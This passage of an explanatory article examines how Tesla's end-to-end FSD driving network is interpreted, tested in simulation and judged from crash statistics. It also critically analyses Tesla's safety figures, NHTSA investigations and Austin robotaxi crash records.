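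The other group, at Purdue University, built a small network with one front camera and trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public data. The network proposes 50 trajectories for the next five seconds and picks one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) report that groups of features matched the intended route (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy. The route is one of the network's inputs, so this is less impressive than it sounds. When they mixed images, routes and past motion in different combinations, the image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs, leaving about two thirds unrelated to the image.

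The image edits are better evidence about causes, and they show that the network responds to lights and signs. Changing a green light to red in a photograph, with everything else left alone, changed the chosen trajectory from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign shortened the trajectory.

Identifying the features responsible was harder. For edits that should make the car stop, the researchers compared how each feature responded to the edit with how much the car braked when they turned that feature up directly. The two agreed in direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so one quantity explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature can respond reliably to red lights but have little effect on the brakes, so an engineer who used that response alone to explain the braking would be wrong.

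The methods and the warning about readable signals also apply to Tesla's network, but the percentages don't, because that network has more cameras, a longer memory and different training. Tesla's engineers could run both kinds of experiment, since they have the internal values and can generate altered video. Outsiders would have to trust Tesla's account of the findings unless the company published the results or gave someone else access.

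### Testing in a generated world

Engineers can test what the car does even if they can't explain why it does it. Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of building the system. The simplest method is to feed recorded video to the new software and compare its actions with the human driver's. Engineers call this an open-loop test because the software's actions don't affect the video it receives next.

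An open-loop test runs the software on recorded driving, and the software's decisions don't change the recording. If it steers slightly too far left, the next frame still comes from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so errors don't build up as they would on a road. If it brakes, the recorded car keeps moving, and the test can't show whether braking would have been enough. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay where the traffic doesn't react to the car. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network can score well on such tests using only the car's past motion. Their own study was entirely open-loop, so it can't show how the altered network would drive over time.

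A closed-loop test needs a world that responds, and Tesla's world simulator supplies one. In a test, the driving network and the simulator take turns:

$$a_t = \pi(o_{\le t}), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim W(o_{\le t},\, a_t)$$

The driving network $\pi$ outputs an action based on the images so far, and the simulator $W$ generates the images that follow. Elluswamy showed about a minute of the generated video, covering all the car's cameras at once.

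Tesla replays old failures in simulation. In one recording, the car drove too close to a person walking a dog, and the driver intervened. Tesla then ran a newer version of the software in a recreation of the scene, and the car gave them more room. This is a sensible way to look for damage caused by retraining, provided that Tesla replays every past failure for each new version, not just the one it meant to fix.

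The simulator's recreation of the scene left out a stop sign. Elluswamy said this didn't matter because the pedestrian and the dog were the important details. He is right for that test, but someone has to decide which details matter in each scene. The simulator is also a poor way to test whether the car stops at stop signs, unless someone checks that the signs are still there.

Tesla can also add hazards that never happened. Engineers take a clip of a car driving straight and change the motion of another vehicle so that it becomes a threat. This helps with events too rare or dangerous to stage, but engineers still have to think of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, describe an AI agent at Mobileye that does some of this work. It studies a failure, proposes a description such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and finds or generates many variations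 to see whether the failure repeats. The aim is to measure

$$\max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

where $G(s)$ produces variations of scenario $s$ with the correct answers, and $\ell$ measures the error of the network $f_\theta$. The formula averages within each scenario and then takes the worst scenario. Unlike an average over all driving, it would pick out a car that always misjudges a fallen motorcyclist, as long as the list of scenarios included one.

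### Who checks the simulator

These tests are reliable only if the generated world behaves like the real one. If simulated drivers yield too readily, a car that drives too aggressively will pass. Elluswamy responds that the simulator and the driving network "are trained differently". The simulator can use information that the driving network doesn't get, which he says lets Tesla verify the two independently.

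Training the two networks separately helps, since they are less likely to make exactly the same mistake. But he also says that both learn from shared data. If Tesla's recordings contain very few fallen motorcyclists, the driving network may handle them badly and the simulator may draw them badly, so the test could miss the problem.

Engineers can check a simulator by giving it the actions that a real driver took and comparing its video with what the cameras recorded. But the tests matter most where the new software does something the driver didn't, and there is no recording of what would have happened then. Perhaps the most convincing evidence would be if engineers used the simulator to predict how often a new version would need a given kind of intervention, and the count on real roads matched. The clips in Elluswamy's talk look realistic, but realistic video can still get the behaviour of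 other drivers wrong.

In one respect, Waymo's driver is less separate from the tools that test it, because the driver, the simulator and the "Critic" that grades the driving all derive from one foundation model. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework", but an error in the shared model could affect all three. Waymo's protection against this is evidence from outside the simulator, including what its driverless cars have encountered on the road.

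### What a regulator can check

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car. Elluswamy's June slides listed the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania among the markets where customers already had FSD or where Tesla was waiting for regulators.

An authority that can't interpret the network has to judge it by its behaviour in tests and by the manufacturer's documents. GM's *Compound AI* argues that because end-to-end systems are opaque, it is hard to ensure their safety with existing evaluation methods. The difficulty is real, though GM has an interest in the argument because it is promoting a more structured design of its own.

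Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gave the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. Driving slowly there is safer if a child runs out, but it holds up the traffic behind. They think society should decide the balance through regulation. A regulator could ask to see the speed rule in a hand-written planner and have it changed. If the planner is learned, the regulator can instead set a speed limit for such streets and test whether the car obeys it, or require a separate layer of code that enforces it.

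## What the record on public roads shows

By June 2026 Tesla's customers had driven 10.8 billion miles with FSD switched on, about 4.1 billion of them on city streets. Tesla sums up this record as the average distance between major collisions, broadly those violent enough to set off an airbag. 天天值得买 reproduced the North American figures from Elluswamy's June slides:

| Roads | Miles per major collision, FSD | Miles per major collision, US average | Ratio |
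|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |
| Highways | 8.9 million | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
| Other roads | 2.9 million | 505,000 | 5.7 |

The ratio for all roads is higher than the ratio for either kind of road. This looks like a mistake but isn't one. Highways have fewer crashes per mile, and FSD miles are more often highway miles. If $h$ is the highway share of FSD driving, the figures imply

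$$\frac{1}{5.1} = \frac{h}{8.9} + \frac{1-h}{2.9}, \qquad h \approx 0.64$$

The same calculation for the US average gives about 42%. If people had used FSD on that mix of roads, the distance between major collisions would have been about 4 million miles and the ratio would have been 5.8. So about a fifth of the headline ratio comes from where people use the system.

The two lower figures in the US column are estimates. Tesla explains on its safety page that the federal data have no matching split between highways and other roads, so it used the proportions from manually driven Teslas.

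Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* lists 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles. A count that large has a margin of error of only about 7%, so chance has little effect on these numbers.

By November 2026 Tesla was advertising that FSD had nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that miles per collision have fallen, even in Tesla's own reports. But it notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in a year. At the June rates for each type of road, that shift would cut the average from 5.1 to about 4.8 million miles per collision even if the software drove no worse.

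### Airbags, tow trucks and old cars

Reuters examined Tesla's method in an investigation of 28 May 2026, which Carrier Management (2026) republished. The biggest fault it found is that Tesla counts crashes of its own cars only if an airbag deployed, but takes the US average from a federal sample of crashes that left at least one vehicle needing a tow. Many of those were too mild to set off an airbag.

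Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average driver. Tesla was then claiming that cars using FSD or Autopilot, its simpler highway system, went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver, but Benedetti found they went about three times as far. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures in November 2025 but kept the mismatch. If the mismatch inflates the newer figures by the same factor, the 7.3 in the table falls to about 2.2, and adjusting for the mix of roads lowers it to about 1.7. This is a rough estimate because Benedetti analyzed the earlier figures, which included Autopilot.

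Tesla defends the tow-away sample as the federal source closest in severity to its own count. It also points out that police never hear of many crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. That point is fair for minor collisions but probably weak for crashes that require a tow. The federal data also record airbag deployments, so Tesla could have used those.

Teslas are also newer, averaging 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for American vehicles, and most manufacturers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in the years between. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters. Koopman dismissed Tesla's November 2025 report as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

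Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or during the five seconds before. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a dangerous situation, and the driver takes over and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts it as a human-driven crash.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these faults with NHTSA in a letter of 16 June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They added that Tesla learns of crashes through the car's own data connection, so it may miss a crash that destroys the transmitter. They also criticized NHTSA for collecting crash reports without requiring the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, and for letting Tesla redact details as business secrets. They asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims and requested an answer by 6 July.

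Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. NHTSA referred questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

### Teslas compared with Teslas

Tesla says on its safety page that the most direct comparison is between FSD and manually driven Teslas. *Article 39*, the evidence Tesla compiled for European approval, makes this comparison by road type for North America in 2025. Cars on FSD had fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking: 69% fewer on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local streets. EVwire reports about 45% fewer on highways.

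This is much better evidence than a comparison with the US average, because the crash definition and reporting system are the same on both sides. The advantage is also much smaller, as these reductions correspond to ratios between about 1.7 and 3.2.

Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and can't establish cause. Drivers decide when to use FSD, so if they switch it off before a snowstorm or a confusing junction, those miles and any crashes count as manual driving. The FSD group also contains only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group seems to include older cars.

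So FSD with an attentive driver may well be safer than the same driver without it. The figures can't measure how safely the software would drive alone, because the driver prevents some of the crashes it would otherwise have.

### What volunteers counted

Interventions come closer to measuring the software itself. The best-known public count is a website run by Elias Martinez, where Tesla owners report their own drives. Writing in Fortune in January 2025, Hetzner reported its figures for miles per critical intervention:

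| Roads | Version 12.5 | Version 13.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85 | 724 |
| City | 21 | 40 |

These numbers are out of date now that Tesla has released version 15, and they were never very reliable. The volunteers were self-selected and chose their own cars and routes. They also decided which interventions were critical, usually without knowing what the car would have done next. A nervous driver who takes over early makes the software look worse, while an enthusiast may make it look better by waiting longer or sticking to roads where it does well.

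The jump in highway performance is a poor test of the end-to-end design, because the 12.5 figure mixes the old highway planner with the new one, and version 13.2 ran only on cars with the newer computer. According to Hetzner, the improvement was much more gradual when measured from the change of planner onward.

Even a poor count of interventions shows how much the human driver does. One critical intervention per 40 city miles and one major collision per 2.9 million miles would mean more than 70,000 critical interventions for each major collision. The two rates come from different software versions and different drivers, and most of those interventions probably didn't prevent a crash. But the gap is so large that the collision rate can't be used as the software's own error rate.

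Tesla doesn't publish its intervention statistics. Former employees told Reuters that two large screens in a Utah office, where staff label driving video for training, displayed miles between interventions. One employee said the number went "up and down like the stock market". Two said each update improved some behaviours and worsened others, as one would expect from retraining a whole network.

Reuters spoke to nine former labellers, who described clips of cars failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, entering construction zones and nearly hitting children. Reuters did not see the clips. Managers assigned the clips, and some teams worked specifically on near-misses, so the accounts are evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often.

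### How many miles would be enough

Suppose serious failures happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, that chance must be no more than 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a system would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than average. If one death occurred, it would need about 395 million miles.

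The rule also helps judge smaller claims. Tesla's European submission reports that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". At 95% confidence, that rules out only rates worse than one collision per 264,000 miles, while Tesla puts the US average for major collisions at one per 699,000 miles. Trained drivers were also supervising the cars.

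The more than 10 billion miles driven on FSD come from many versions, each a different network, so the total doesn't mean that any single version has passed the 250 million mark. Suppose five versions drove 50 million miles each and nobody died. The combined miles would support a claim about the average of the five, but the newest version's own 50 million miles couldn't exclude a rate of 6 deaths per 100 million. Counting the older miles in its favour assumes that it is at least as safe as its predecessors, which is what needs to be tested.

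Supervised miles have another problem. If the software makes a potentially fatal error at rate $f$, and the driver fails to correct a fraction $p$ of those errors, the road record shows only

$$\lambda_{\text{supervised}} = f \times p$$

If the driver catches 99 of every 100 errors, the software would be 100 times as dangerous without supervision as with it. More supervised miles give a better estimate of the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the driver misses, but they don't separate the two.

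The public also can't easily count the deaths involving FSD. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the federal reports for July 2026, four of them fatal, but these figures combine Autopilot with FSD. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also couldn't separate the two systems because the records were redacted.

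### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA's defect investigations describe individual failures that don't show up in averages. On 7 October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into traffic violations, PE25012, which covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) records 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and no deaths.

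In six of the crashes, a car on FSD drove into an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Other reports describe cars entering opposing lanes, crossing double yellow lines, or going straight from a lane marked for turning. The car in Musk's 2023 livestream made a similar error when it set off on a signal meant for another lane.

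Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so they are unlikely to have been random errors. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there, but this is reassuring only if the fix also works at similar intersections.

The October document lists 44 complaints. By 3 December NHTSA had 62, along with 4 media reports and 14 crash reports from manufacturers' filings, 80 in all, though news of an investigation tends to bring in more complaints. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, including what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Tesla may be able to answer some of this from the network's auxiliary outputs.

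The agency also asked for the software version in each incident and for monthly mileage. It could use these to compare violations per mile before and after version 12, though it would still have to account for changes in roads and drivers. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer the questions about tests and design changes. By agreement, those answers would cover only FSD (Supervised), excluding the earlier Beta versions and therefore most of the hand-written planner's history. At the end of May, Reuters still listed the investigation as active.

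### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a second investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect: the system fails to detect that its cameras' view is impaired and to warn the driver in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, any warning came just before impact.

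Tesla started work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla told the agency that it couldn't identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data, so NHTSA thinks there may have been more.

On 2 July 2026, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for much more information, including detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, monthly mileage in each driving mode, and all the material behind an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers from 12 August to 23 September.

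This investigation is mainly about sensors. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, well before version 12, and a hand-written planner would have had the same trouble with blinded cameras. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, before any customer had version 12, so the car almost certainly had the old planner. NHTSA has asked for the software version in each crash. The red-light cases are more relevant to the learned planner, but that investigation covers every version of FSD, and either design can misread a signal. Neither investigation isolates the effect of training the system end to end.

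### Driverless cars in Austin

Tesla's taxis in Austin provide some evidence of how its software performs without a driver in the seat. Tesla began removing the human monitors from the cars on 22 January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim from its July earnings call. Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as "notable", because Motorhead's tally of NHTSA filings lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

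That makes 24 crashes in what Motorhead puts at nearly 2 million miles, or about one per 83,000 miles. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be between one per 56,000 miles and one per 130,000. This rate isn't comparable with Tesla's US average of one per 699,000 miles, because the filings include minor crashes. One of the 24 crashes put someone in hospital.

If both mileage figures are right, the cars were more likely getting safer, although Motorhead takes the late-summer rise in crashes as a sign that they are getting less safe. The fleet had nine crashes in about 380,000 miles by the end of July, or about one per 42,000 miles. It had 15 in August and September over roughly 1.6 million further miles, or about one per 107,000. The periods don't match exactly, but the fleet's mileage grew much faster than its crashes.

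Three of the driverless crashes happened while a remote operator was steering, so they reveal little about the network's driving, although in most such cases the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. The service uses a modified version of FSD, and former employees told Reuters that Tesla had filmed and labelled the service area for months before the launch. Its record therefore doesn't show how well customers' FSD drives on unfamiliar roads. Even without a death, 2 million miles is less than 1% of the 250 million needed.

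Two newer federal files concern these cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened on 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered service. It examines how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards and whether Tesla decided some of those standards don't apply to it, but not the driving software.

The other file, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), was opened on 9 October in response to a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis speed past schools. It lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. NHTSA is still deciding whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the cause could be a missed sign or, as with rolling stops, a habit copied from human drivers. It could also be a choice by Tesla, which asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does.
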